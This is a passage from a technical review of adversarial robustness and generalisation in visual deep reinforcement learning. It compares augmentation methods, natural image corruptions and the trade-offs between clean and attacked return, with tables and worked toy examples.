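| Miner | 7.87 | 10.62 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| Maze | 7.77 | 9.09 | 4.79 | 5.37 |
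| CaveFlyer | 6.14 | 6.78 | 4.77 | 5.46 |
| Jumper | 8.41 | 8.46 | 5.96 | 5.65 |
| StarPilot | 26.17 | 24.61 | 26.56 | 21.86 |
| BossFight | 6.87 | 4.11 | 6.40 | 2.88 |

Style transfer was compared with PPO and with PPO plus random blocks of colour. Over all sixteen games, it had the best training score on ten but the best score on new levels on only five. It seems to have helped agents learn the training levels more often than it helped them apply what they had learned to new ones. On Miner, for example, its lead over PPO shrank from 2.75 points in training to 0.50 on new levels. On BossFight, the agent trained with style transfer did much worse than PPO even in training.

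Rahman and Xue also tested the walker from the Distracting Control Suite with background videos and robot colours that differed between training and testing. Their agent did better than PPO in both conditions, but the results varied widely between runs.

### Changing amplitude and keeping phase

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In *Fourier Guided Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Hwang (2025) change the amplitudes and keep the phases, because the phases hold most of the information about where things are.

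A row of four pixels with brightness (0, 0, 1, 0) shows why this can work. Its four waves all have amplitude 1, and moving the bright pixel changes only their phases. Raising the amplitude of the constant wave from 1 to 2 gives (0.25, 0.25, 1.25, 0.25), which brightens the whole row and leaves the object in place. But removing the fastest wave gives (−0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25), which weakens the object and adds ripples around it. Keeping the phase therefore preserves the content only if the amplitude changes are moderate.

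The method, FGA3, chooses the amplitudes adversarially, combining the critic's loss, which identifies difficult images, with the cosine similarity between image features, which measures how far the altered image has moved from the original in meaning. Lee and Hwang report significantly better performance in unseen environments on Procgen and DMControl-GB, a set of simulated robot tasks with altered colours and backgrounds. According to AIRLab's *One Paper Accepted To AAAI* (2024), the DMControl-GB comparison used three runs after 500,000 frames of training. Their later diffusion study does not test FGA3, so it doesn't show which approach performs better.

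*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to driving policies that train in simulation and then control a real vehicle. The method weights the Fourier changes by how strongly different parts of the input influence the policy, then blends the altered image with the original. It starts only once the agent's average episode reward reaches a threshold, because strong changes could disrupt learning before the agent can drive. PAADA's 50 ordinary epochs serve the same purpose, but with a reward threshold the starting point depends on how fast the agent learns.

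### New backgrounds for simulated robots

The diffusion method of Lee and Hwang, called DGA2, uses the critic's gradient for the opposite purpose from an attack. The program computes |∂Q/∂s|, the size of the critic's gradient at each pixel, and scales it to a mask S between 0 and 1. It then blends the original image s with a picture d from an image-generating network:

s_aug = S · s + (1 − S) · d

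An attack on the critic changes the pixels that most affect the estimated value. DGA2 keeps those pixels and replaces the rest, so the robot stays visible against a new background. Training moves to less familiar backgrounds as the agent's return improves.

The largest gains came on Video Hard, a DMControl-GB setting that replaces the whole background with unfamiliar images. Averaged over five tasks, SAC scored 136 without augmentation, 351 when Lee and Hwang blended in images from another dataset, and 616 with DGA2. In another test, on the walking task, adapting the background to the agent's progress gave an average of 567 over the four test settings. Changing the background after every episode without adapting it gave 533, compared with 487 for keeping one background throughout. Performance fell when the backgrounds responded much more or much less strongly to changes in return.

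The success of DGA2, which is not an adversarial method, suggests that varied, recognisable scenes matter more for this kind of test than finding the worst one. The more recent *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) reports Video Hard scores on the walking task of 920 for its own method, ACO-MoE, and 814 for an earlier one, SMG. The best score on that task in Lee and Hwang's comparison was 567. The two studies trained their agents separately, and even their scores for the same baseline differ, so their results are only roughly comparable. When the robot had to spin an object with its finger, ACO-MoE scored only 490, while SMG scored 910.

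The results are more mixed for robot hands. Lee and Hwang added DGA2 to PIE-G, a method that uses a pretrained image network, and tested it on two simulated tasks from the Adroit benchmark. With difficult video backgrounds, success at opening a door rose from 41.3% to 53.0%, but success at hammering a nail fell from 45.7% to 22.0%. With strong colour changes, hammering success also fell, from 49.3% to 36.0%. This may be because the mask replaced small details that hammering needs, such as the position of the nail, but the experiment doesn't test this.

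### When the physics changes

Changed dynamics, such as a heavier leg or a slippery floor, are a different problem. The style-transfer method of Rahman and Xue assumes that the dynamics stay the same across levels. The tests with new colours and backgrounds also leave the robot's physics unchanged, so they provide little evidence about transfer to new dynamics.

Two studies from 2017 tested this with changed dynamics. Mandlekar and colleagues trained agents on four simulated control problems with gradient-based perturbations, and these agents were more resilient to altered physical parameters than agents trained with earlier robust methods. However, they perturbed the simulated physics and the robot's true state as well as its observations, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to perturbed observations alone. Pattanaik and colleagues perturbed only the observations. Their retrained agents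 coped better with changed physics on two classic control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, and on the simulated robots Hopper and HalfCheetah.

The earlier example of the leaning walker shows how training on false readings could help with unfamiliar dynamics. The attacker could change the agent's correction by at most 0.015 per step. Suppose a heavier torso makes the lean grow by 20% per step instead of 10%. At a lean of 0.1, the extra growth is 0.01, which the attacker could also have produced with a false reading. At a lean of 0.3, it is 0.03, twice the attacker's limit. Small false readings can therefore imitate this change in physics only when the walker is nearly upright.

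The outcome also depends on how the agent adapts to the attack, so two defences against the same attack could have opposite effects under changed physics. With its original correction of 0.3 times the reading, the agent can recover from a lean that grows by up to 30% per step. Playing episodes under attack might teach it to correct by 0.6 times the reading, which raises the limit to 60%. A smoothness penalty that reduces the correction to 0.2 lowers the limit to 20%, making the agent more vulnerable to the heavier torso.

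A stronger correction isn't always safer either. If new motors made every correction four times as strong, the original agent would turn a lean of 0.1 into −0.01, close to upright. The agent that corrects by 0.6 would turn it into −0.13 and then swing further at every step until it fell.

A designer who can alter the simulator can prepare an agent for new dynamics more directly by varying masses and friction during training. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman and Xue note that adversarial methods of this kind often need access to those physical parameters, while their perturber network needs only the observations and the policy. Perturbed observations are therefore easier to apply when the simulator is closed, although their experiments do not change the robots' physics.

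## Are attack-resistant agents weaker against ordinary changes in the image?

Training against small perturbations can make an agent more fragile under ordinary changes in the image, but the evidence that it usually does is weak. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, reported that the performance of adversarially trained Atari agents collapsed under brightness changes that barely affected normally trained agents. A 2025 test by other researchers found the opposite for brightness and contrast, and mixed results for rotation and shifts.

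### Six ways to alter a frame

Korkmaz first tested ordinary agents under six kinds of image change in five games: BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot. One changed brightness and contrast by multiplying every pixel by α and adding β. The others were a median blur, a rotation, a shift of one or two pixels, a perspective change that moved the corners of the image by at most three pixels, and compression artefacts. None of these changes requires access to the agent's network.

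The measure of harm, called impact, is

I = (clean return − altered return) / (clean return − lowest possible return)

so 0 means no loss and 1 means the lowest score the game allows. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

Korkmaz set the size of each change separately for each game; rotations, for example, ranged from 1.4 to 5 degrees. Korkmaz compared these changes with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action. The distance between each altered frame and the original was measured with LPIPS, which uses the internal activations of an image-recognition network to approximate human judgements of similarity. In 27 of the 30 combinations of game and change, the natural change was closer to the original than the attack was, and it usually lowered the return by about as much or more. In JamesBond, the brightness and contrast change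 had an impact of 0.913 at a distance of 0.011, while the attack had an impact of 0.451 at a distance of 0.262.

The sizes were therefore compared but not matched, and the distances vary widely even within one game. Korkmaz calls the changes imperceptible, which is hard to accept for some of them. The Pong setting (α = 1.7, β = 40) raises a pixel's brightness from 100 to 210, assuming the usual scale from 0 to 255. The Riverraid setting (α = 2.4, β = −275) gives a negative value to every pixel with a brightness below about 115. Sun and colleagues found that people can easily see the three-degree rotation and the largest shift in Pong. Visibility matters little to a designer worried about a badly mounted camera, but it matters to the claim that natural changes are as subtle as attacks.

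### Ordinary and adversarially trained agents compared

Korkmaz applied the same changes to two kinds of adversarially trained agent in BankHeist and Pong. SA-DDQN uses the DQN version of the smoothness penalty, and RADIAL uses bounds on the Q-values over the whole perturbation budget. The ordinary agents used double DQN (DDQN), a variant that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values. The table gives the impact on each.

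| Change | BankHeist, ordinary | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
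| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures do not support the claim. Nearly every agent lost almost all of its score, and every gap larger than 0.04 favours the adversarially trained agents. The settings came from the first experiment, where they had driven ordinary agents close to the lowest score, so the adversarially trained agents had almost no room to score lower than them.

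The claim rests instead on a second experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the compression, brightness, rotation and contrast changes. Korkmaz reports that ordinary agents were more robust over a wide range of strengths. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness (1% to 8% of the 255-point scale) had an impact close to 1 on the adversarially trained agents and a negligible impact on the ordinary ones. The experiment did not include blur, under which SA-DDQN did so well.

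Neither SA-DDQN nor RADIAL stores perturbed observations with the original action and reward. The experiments therefore test adversarial training in the broad sense, and an agent trained on augmented data might behave differently.

### The frequency explanation

In an image's Fourier transform, low spatial frequencies describe broad variations, and high frequencies describe fine detail and sharp edges. A uniform change in brightness has a frequency of zero. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training protects agents against high-frequency perturbations, which include most attacks, but leaves them more vulnerable to perturbations at other frequencies.

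Training against attacks could make a network more sensitive to changes in brightness, as an example with a row of four pixels shows. Suppose the network has a broad detector that adds up the four values and a fine detector that computes the first minus the second plus the third minus the fourth. Broad patterns are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so let the broad pattern contribute 0.3 per pixel and the fine one 0.02. The broad detector then reads 1.2 and the fine one 0.08. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.02 can lower either reading by 0.08, which erases the fine signal but leaves 1.12 of the broad one. Training against this attacker therefore teaches the network to rely on the broad detector. But if the whole row becomes brighter by 0.1, the broad reading rises by 0.4, while the fine reading stays the same.

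Research on image classifiers had already found this pattern. Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, showed that adversarial training made classifiers more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and contrast changes, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. On the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 85.66% with ordinary training and 55.29% with adversarial training. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes this work and similar results from another group, whose perturbation tests showed that ordinary classifiers are sensitive to all but low frequencies and adversarially trained ones are sensitive to low frequencies.

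Training classifiers on low-frequency perturbations did not make them more robust to low-frequency changes when Yin's group tried it, and performance in fog got worse, according to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021). The group concluded that low-frequency changes involve no clear trade-off, so the idea that sensitivity simply moves from one end of the spectrum to the other is incomplete even for classifiers.

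The argument may also be weaker for Atari than for photographs. Pong's ball is small and bright against a plain background. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 1/255 can't erase it, so adversarial training does little to make the agent ignore such fine detail.

### Does the explanation fit the agents?

The Fourier evidence for agents comes from *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, also by Korkmaz. For frames from RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the study computed the smallest Carlini-Wagner perturbation that changed the agent's action, with every pixel changing by less than 1/255. It then summed the perturbation's energy at each frequency and averaged the results. In all three games, the energy lay at lower frequencies for SA-DDQN than for DDQN. The paper concludes only that adversarially trained agents "may be more sensitive" to low-frequency perturbations.

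That caution is justified, because the frequency of the smallest successful perturbation shows where an agent is weakest but not how weak it is. Suppose an ordinary agent changes its action after a high-frequency perturbation of length 1 or a low-frequency one of length 3, while an adversarially trained agent changes its action only at length 6 for high frequencies and length 4 for low ones. The adversarially trained agent is weakest at low frequencies, yet it withstands larger perturbations than the ordinary agent of both kinds.

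If the explanation is right, an agent that relies on broad patterns should also lose less return under blur and compression, which remove fine detail, and more under changes in brightness. The blur results mostly fit this prediction, but Korkmaz lists compression among the changes that harmed adversarially trained agents more. Rotation also fits poorly, since Korkmaz classes it as a high-frequency change but reports a disadvantage for those agents.

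Another measurement in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* suggests that adversarial training concentrates sensitivity on fewer pixels. The study set each pixel to zero in turn and used the agent's own value estimates for the original frame to calculate how much value it would lose from the resulting change of action. It then divided the sum of these losses by their Euclidean length. If k pixels matter equally and the rest not at all, this ratio is √k, so squaring it gives a rough count of the pixels that matter. In Pong the count falls from about 2,480 of the 7,056 pixels for the ordinary agent to about 4 for the adversarially trained one. It also falls from about 1,475 to 24 in BankHeist, 1,099 to 128 in RoadRunner and 2,887 to 419 in Freeway. Setting a bright pixel to zero changes it by far more than the 1/255 allowed in training, so these agents were never trained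 to withstand it.

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used gradients to find the single direction to which an agent is most sensitive across all frames of ten episodes. For SA-DDQN, this direction was concentrated in small patches of the image, in different places from those that mattered to the ordinary agent. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the gradient's size also varied more from frame to frame, which suggests that the agent is stable at most moments and very unstable at a few.

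The Fourier transform of this direction was more evenly spread for the adversarially trained agents, rather than simply shifted towards low frequencies. Concentrated sensitivity would produce this even spread, since a single bright pixel contains all frequencies in equal amounts. The 2021 and 2024 analyses do not strictly contradict each other, because they measure different things, but the 2024 analysis gives the low-frequency explanation little support.

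The 2024 study also suggests a simpler reason why protection might not carry over. Korkmaz computed the most sensitive direction from altered frames and measured how much of the sensitivity on unaltered frames it captured, relative to the best possible direction. In Freeway, a direction from a separate unaltered run captured 99%. A direction from frames with altered brightness and contrast captured 87%, one from blurred frames 27%, and one from rotated frames 14%. If rotation gives an agent new weak points, training it against perturbations of upright frames would not protect against many of them, whatever their frequency.

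A second 2024 paper, Korkmaz's *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that adversarially trained agents are neither safe nor robust, and that ordinary agents generalise better. It summarises the experiments published from 2021 to 2023 and adds no new ones.

### Perturbations that carry over between games

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested a disturbance that lies between an attack and a natural change. Korkmaz computed an adversarial perturbation for an agent on one random frame of one game, then added it to every frame of another game. The perturbation was not optimised against the agent that received it. Its magnitude was set so that random noise of the same magnitude did little harm.

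Across six games, patterns made with the elastic-net method, which changes fewer pixels than the Carlini-Wagner method, had an impact of between 0.312 (TimePilot) and 0.993 (CrazyClimber). The impact of noise never exceeded 0.078. Carlini-Wagner patterns carried over much less reliably, with an impact above 0.9 in RoadRunner and Pong, 0.304 in JamesBond and below 0.04 in the other three games.

A fixed pattern can do more harm than perturbations computed separately for each frame. In JamesBond, a single elastic-net pattern taken from the same game had an impact of 0.612, compared with 0.098 for separate perturbations. The fixed pattern kept pushing the agent towards one action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles, while the separate perturbations pushed it towards a different action each time.

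Korkmaz then added patterns computed on ordinary agents to the frames seen by SA-DDQN agents, with the following impacts.

| Game played by SA-DDQN | Random noise | Pattern from the same game | Pattern from another game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

In RoadRunner and Pong, the patterns in the last column came from CrazyClimber. An attacker could therefore do serious damage to an adversarially trained agent without access to its network or even to its game. The paper concludes that the two kinds of agent share exactly the same sensitive directions, but these figures cannot establish that. Elastic-net patterns from other games had a larger impact on ordinary agents than on adversarially trained ones in all three games (0.816, 0.946 and 0.496 for ordinary agents), although the source games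 may differ. On that comparison, adversarial training still gave some protection.

The patterns also probably exceeded the budget that SA-DDQN was trained for, which limits the change in each pixel to 1/255. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by that amount gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 0.33. If a pattern of the same length is spread evenly over 100 pixels, each changes by about 0.033, more than eight times the limit. The experiment fixed the L2 length, so such concentrated patterns were possible, and the elastic-net method tends to produce them.

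### An independent test

All the agent studies so far are by one author and use Atari games and variants of DQN. In 2025, Sun and colleagues repeated four of the natural changes while comparing their diffusion attack with earlier attacks. The table gives the returns of an ordinary DQN agent and of SA-DQN, which uses the same smoothness penalty. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and a good Freeway agent scores about 34.

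| Change | Pong, DQN | Pong, SA-DQN | Freeway, DQN | Freeway, SA-DQN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

SA-DQN did worse than DQN in only two of the eight comparisons, rotation and shift in Freeway. Its clearest advantages were under brightness and contrast in Pong and under blur in Freeway. The Pong result contradicts both the frequency explanation and the earlier study. A score of 11 corresponds to an impact of about 0.24 if the agent normally scores 21, whereas the earlier study's SA-DDQN agent had an impact of 1.0 under the same kind of change.

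Different strengths of brightness and contrast might explain this, as might different versions of SA-DQN, since one is trained with a gradient search and another with convex relaxation. In BankHeist, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports that a gradient attack cut the gradient-trained version's return from 1248.8 to 965.8, but the convex version's only from 1236.0 to 1232.2. The test by Sun and colleagues is also small. Most of its DQN and SA-DQN scores show no variation, which suggests that it used one deterministic agent of each kind, playing almost the same game each time. The test shows that the disadvantage isn't universal, but it is too small to estimate how often the disadvantage occurs.

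Differences in clean return complicate the Freeway results. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, ordinary DQN scored 33.9 in Freeway without perturbation, and the convex version of SA-DQN scored 30.0. If the agents in the 2025 test started from similar levels, SA-DQN lost 20% of its return under the shift and DQN lost 23%, which reverses their order, but SA-DQN still lost more under rotation (30% against 22%). The impact measure in the earlier study avoids this problem by comparing each agent with its own clean return, but it does not show which agent earns more. In a game with a minimum score of 0, an agent that falls from 1200 to 600 has a larger impact than one that falls from 800 to 500, but still scores higher.

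### Changes outside the budget

SA-DDQN's usual Atari budget allows each pixel to change by at most 1/255. Shifting an image by one pixel can turn a row of (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 1), which changes two pixels by 255 times that limit. Rotation has the same effect at sharp edges. Even the smallest brightness change that reportedly made adversarially trained agents collapse, 3.1 on a scale of 255, is about three times the budget. The training method only aims to resist changes within the budget, so these failures don't contradict its claims.

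*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) tested pretrained RADIAL agents on Atari games and found that they did well against adversarial attacks with a small budget but failed when the budget was high. But a lack of protection outside the budget can't explain the whole brightness result, because the ordinarily trained agents had no protection either and the brightness change hardly affected them. If that result holds up, adversarial training removed a tolerance for brightness changes that ordinary training had produced.

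Designers who know which natural changes to expect can prepare for them directly. Sun and colleagues also tested DMBP, a defence that uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true frame. When DMBP was trained only on unaltered frames, the agent's Pong score stayed between 14.6 and 20 under the four changes in the table. After DMBP was trained further on randomly rotated and shifted frames, the agent scored 20 under a three-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels along one axis and one pixel along the other.

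## Why does return without attack fall, and must it?

An agent sometimes has to give up clean return to gain protection, but only where an attacker can make one state look like another that calls for a different action. The largest measured losses probably have another cause. Training against a very strong attacker seems to get stuck at a poor policy, and choosing the perturbations differently removed most of these losses.

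### How much return is lost

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with either ordinary PPO or worst-case policy optimisation, which maximises return against the strongest attacker within the budget. They trained 17 agents per method, picked the one with median performance and averaged its return over 50 episodes. The attacked return in the table is the lowest under six attacks, including Robust Sarsa and two learned adversaries. Ant is a four-legged robot.

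| Problem (budget) | PPO, clean | PPO, attacked | Worst-case, clean | Worst-case, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3081 | 79 | 2101 | 1001 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4662 | 336 | 2095 | 1270 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5048 | −213 | 1412 | 1079 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5381 | −3107 | 1709 | 1648 |

Worst-case optimisation raised the attacked return on every robot, but it reduced the clean return by between a third and almost three quarters. The loss was even larger on Humanoid, where clean return fell from 5227 to 551. The ordinary Humanoid agent earned more than that even under attack, with a return of at least 910 under each of the four attacks used there, which did not include the learned adversaries.

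Li and colleagues also measure robustness as the share of clean return that an agent loses under attack. The Ant agent loses only about 4%, which looks excellent by that measure. But its clean return is so low that the ordinary agent does slightly better even under the action-difference attack (1768).

The practical version of worst-case optimisation is a form of adversarial augmentation. The program collects episodes without attack. For each recorded action, it searches for the false observation that minimises the PPO objective. The agent trains on this observation with the original action and advantage. The probability ratio still uses the old policy's probability of the action given the true observation, which reduces the bias that swapped observations otherwise cause in PPO.

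Two results suggest that protection against attack did not require losing all of that return. The Hopper agent earned 2101 without attack but 3156, about 50% more, under the critic attack, so its behaviour on true readings clearly had room for improvement. On HalfCheetah, adding the ordinary PPO loss to worst-case optimisation raised the return without attack from 1412 to 4997, while the return under attack rose by only 0.6%.

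Other forms of adversarial training reduce clean return much less. In the same experiments, agents trained with the smoothness penalty had higher clean returns than ordinary PPO on Hopper (3518), the walker (4875) and Humanoid (6315), and slightly lower ones on HalfCheetah and Ant. Zhang and colleagues had also found that robust training noticeably improved clean return in a number of environments.

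### When two states look alike

A small example shows when a loss is unavoidable. Suppose a robot spends half its time in each of two states, which its sensor reads as 0.0 and 0.1. Each state needs a different action, worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The robot has no memory, so it decides from the current reading alone.

With a budget of 0.04, the attacker can raise the first reading to 0.04 at most and lower the second to 0.06 at most. An agent that switches action at 0.05 always chooses the right action, so protecting it against the attack doesn't reduce its return without attack.

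With a budget of 0.06, the attacker can show 0.05 in both states. Whatever the agent does at 0.05, its chances of being right in the two states add up to 1, so it can't guarantee an average return above 0.5. Its clean return can still be 1, because it never sees 0.05 unless attacked. It can take the right action at 0.0 and 0.1, and act at random when the observation is between 0.04 and 0.06.

With a budget of 0.1 or more, the attacker can make each state look like the other. An agent that is right with probability p on clean readings, where p is at least 0.5, is then right with probability at most 1 − p under the worst attack. If it is always right without attack, its guaranteed return is 0. If it is right 90% of the time, its guaranteed return is 0.1. If it ignores the sensor and tosses a coin, it gets 0.5 with or without attack. At these budgets, raising the guaranteed return therefore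 lowers the return without attack by the same amount.

Real sensor readings are usually continuous, which may give an agent good reason to leave a safety margin. Suppose a car should brake if an obstacle is nearer than 0.5 and drive on otherwise, with distances spread evenly from 0 to 1. The penalty is 3 for failing to brake and 1 for braking needlessly. With an attack budget of 0.02, a car that brakes below 0.5 can lose 0.08 on average, of which 0.06 comes from failing to brake at true distances between 0.48 and 0.5. If it brakes below 0.52 instead, it always brakes when it should, but an attack can make it brake needlessly at distances from 0.5 to 0.54, for an average loss of 0.04. The margin therefore halves the loss under attack but adds a loss of 0.02 when there is no attack.

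### No policy is best in every state

Zhang and colleagues proved that a best policy against the strongest attacker may not exist. By their demanding standard, a policy is best only if no other policy has a higher guaranteed return in any state. No policy meets this standard in the two-state example at a budget of 0.06. A policy that takes the first action at every ambiguous reading guarantees a return of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, the opposite policy guarantees 0 and 1, and no policy guarantees 1 in both.

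They also proved that a stochastic policy can outperform every deterministic one, which never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process. In the example, choosing at random at ambiguous readings guarantees 0.5 in each state, while any deterministic policy guarantees only 0 in at least one state.

The lack of a best policy need not stop a designer, who can decide how much each state matters and maximise the weighted average. In the example, all these policies average 0.5 if the states count equally. The theorem rules out only a policy that is best under every possible weighting. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves the same result for several agents acting together.

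Memory can remove some of these conflicts. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* notes that problems with imperfect observations typically require a policy that uses the history. If the two states in the example alternate and the first reading is genuine, an agent that counts its steps can be right every time, whatever the attacker shows it later. The limit of 1 − p applies only to agents that rely on the current reading alone.

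### If the attacker cannot change the right action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argued that such conflicts are rare. They considered agents with a finite number of actions and assumed that no perturbation within the budget changes which action is best. For every state s and every state s′ with ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ε,

argmaxₐ Q\*(s′, a) = argmaxₐ Q\*(s, a)

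where Q\* gives the value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards and nobody attacks. Under this assumption, a best policy against the strongest attacker exists, and it is the same as the ordinary optimal policy. That policy takes the action that suits what it sees, and by assumption the same action also suits the true state. Clean and attacked returns are then equal, and robustness costs nothing.

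The assumption fits many of the attacks on Atari agents. In Li and colleagues' examples, gradient attacks change what a trained DQN does without changing which action is best, and a human player looking at the perturbed frame would not play differently.

The condition is very strong, however, if it must hold in every state. If the states form a continuous range, steps shorter than ε connect any state to any other. The best action would have to stay the same at each step, so a single action would have to be best everywhere. If different states need different actions, the condition can therefore hold exactly only when gaps separate those states. Atari frames may have such gaps, since moving a bright ball by one pixel changes the image by far more than the usual budget of 1/255. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, and its best torques change with almost every reading, so the exact condition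 would exclude nearly all perturbations.

Li and colleagues acknowledge exceptions and prove that they lie within ε of states where two actions tie or where Q\* jumps. They estimate that the exceptions make up about εᵈ of the state space, where d is the number of dimensions. This share is tiny for a robot with many sensors, but the estimate holds only if the ties and jumps occur at isolated points. Usually they form surfaces, because a boundary separates the region where one action is best from the region where another is. In the braking example, 4% of states lie within 0.02 of the boundary, and this share would be the same if the car had 16 more sensors that did not affect when it should brake.

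However, an exception often reduces return only slightly, because if Q\* changes smoothly, two actions have almost the same value near the boundary between them. Small losses can still add up over a long episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 0.01 at every step amounts to 1. Exceptions reduce return most where a small difference in the true state has large consequences, as when the car has just enough room to stop.

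The condition also compares only real states with one another. It holds in the two-state example with a budget of 0.06, because the states are 0.1 apart and the attacker cannot make either state look like the other. But an attacker who can show 0.05, which is not the reading of any real state, can still halve the guaranteed return. If the attacker can show any number, the states need to be more than 2ε apart.

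*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* restricts the attacker to perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged, rather than assuming that every perturbation within the full budget does so. The allowed set can shrink near a boundary where the optimal action changes, which effectively gives each state its own budget. But a real attacker has no reason to obey this restriction, so the result applies to attacks that fool the network, not to attacks that hide information the agent needs.

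### Accurate on average and wrong nearby

Ordinary training produces fragile agents even if the ordinary optimum is already robust. Li and colleagues (2024) attribute this to how training measures error. A network never learns Q\* exactly, and training makes its error small on average, which allows large errors in very small regions.

Suppose the states lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the network chooses the wrong action in strips of width 0.0001, one every 0.01. It is wrong in only 1% of states and earns nearly full return without attack. But no state is more than 0.005 from a strip, so an attacker who can shift observations by 0.005 can cause a mistake in any state.

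Li and colleagues prove that this can happen for any measure of error that averages over states. Keeping the largest error small prevents it. If the best action is worth 1 more than the next best, and the network's estimates are always off by less than 0.5, the network cannot reverse the order of the two actions in any strip. In their example, the only vulnerable states left are those close to a genuine boundary, with a total width of about 2ε. They used this result to design CAR-DQN, a variant of DQN that approximately minimises the largest error instead of the average one.

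The proof shows that such a network can exist, but not that trained networks look like this. Kos and Song's fragmented map of an Atari agent's choices is consistent with that possibility.

### How training gets stuck

A policy that performs well both with and without attack may exist even if training fails to find it. Gradient-based training improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small change raises the objective. In the 2025 study, Li and colleagues prove that both ordinary and worst-case training approach such stopping points, which need not be the best policy. The proof requires smoothness conditions that they acknowledge may not hold strictly for deep networks.

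They argue that a strong attacker creates more places where training can get stuck at a poor policy. A policy's value under attack is never higher than its clean value, but the gap is small for robust policies and large for fragile ones. Subtracting this gap from the clean value therefore creates deep valleys between policies that were previously connected by a steady climb.

Their toy example has two states and two actions, A and B. In state 1, A earns −0.45 and leads to state 2 with probability 0.3, while B earns −0.1 but leads there with probability 0.01. In state 2, both actions earn 0.5, but A keeps the agent there with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.01. The discount factor is 0.9. The attacker can show the agent either state as the other. The table gives the value of each deterministic policy, averaged over the two starting states.

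| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value without attack | Value under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| B | B | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| B | A | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| A | A | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| A | B | −2.09 | −2.09 |

The best policy always takes A, so the attacker cannot harm it by swapping the states, and robustness and clean return don't conflict in this problem. Without an attacker, an agent that starts by always taking B can also reach the best policy easily. It first learns to take A in state 2, which raises that state's value to 0.22. Once it can stay in state 2, taking A in state 1 to get there becomes worthwhile too, despite the immediate loss of reward.

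Under the strongest attack, the intermediate policy becomes the worst policy of all, because the attacker swaps the two states and the agent takes A in state 1 and B in state 2. The agent could avoid this by raising the probability of A equally in both states, since swapping them would then change nothing. But its value would first fall from −0.65 to about −0.93, and would not return to −0.65 until the agent took A about 63% of the time. Every small change from always taking B therefore lowers the value under attack, so training stays at that policy.

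Policies that lose nothing to the attacker form two regions that touch at a single point, where the agent takes A with probability about 0.78 in both states. Training would have to pass through that point to get from the poor policy to the best one without ever making the agent vulnerable. Li and colleagues found that training from about one third of starting policies ended at the poor policy.

### Training against a less harmful attacker

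Li and colleagues' remedy is BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation). It still trains the agent to earn as much as possible on perturbed observations, but it no longer chooses the perturbations that lower return the most. For each state s, it chooses the allowed observation x that changes the agent's action probabilities most:

ν(s) = argmaxₓ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|x))

"Bilevel" means that the agent and the attacker pursue different goals, where in worst-case optimisation one maximises the same return that the other minimises.

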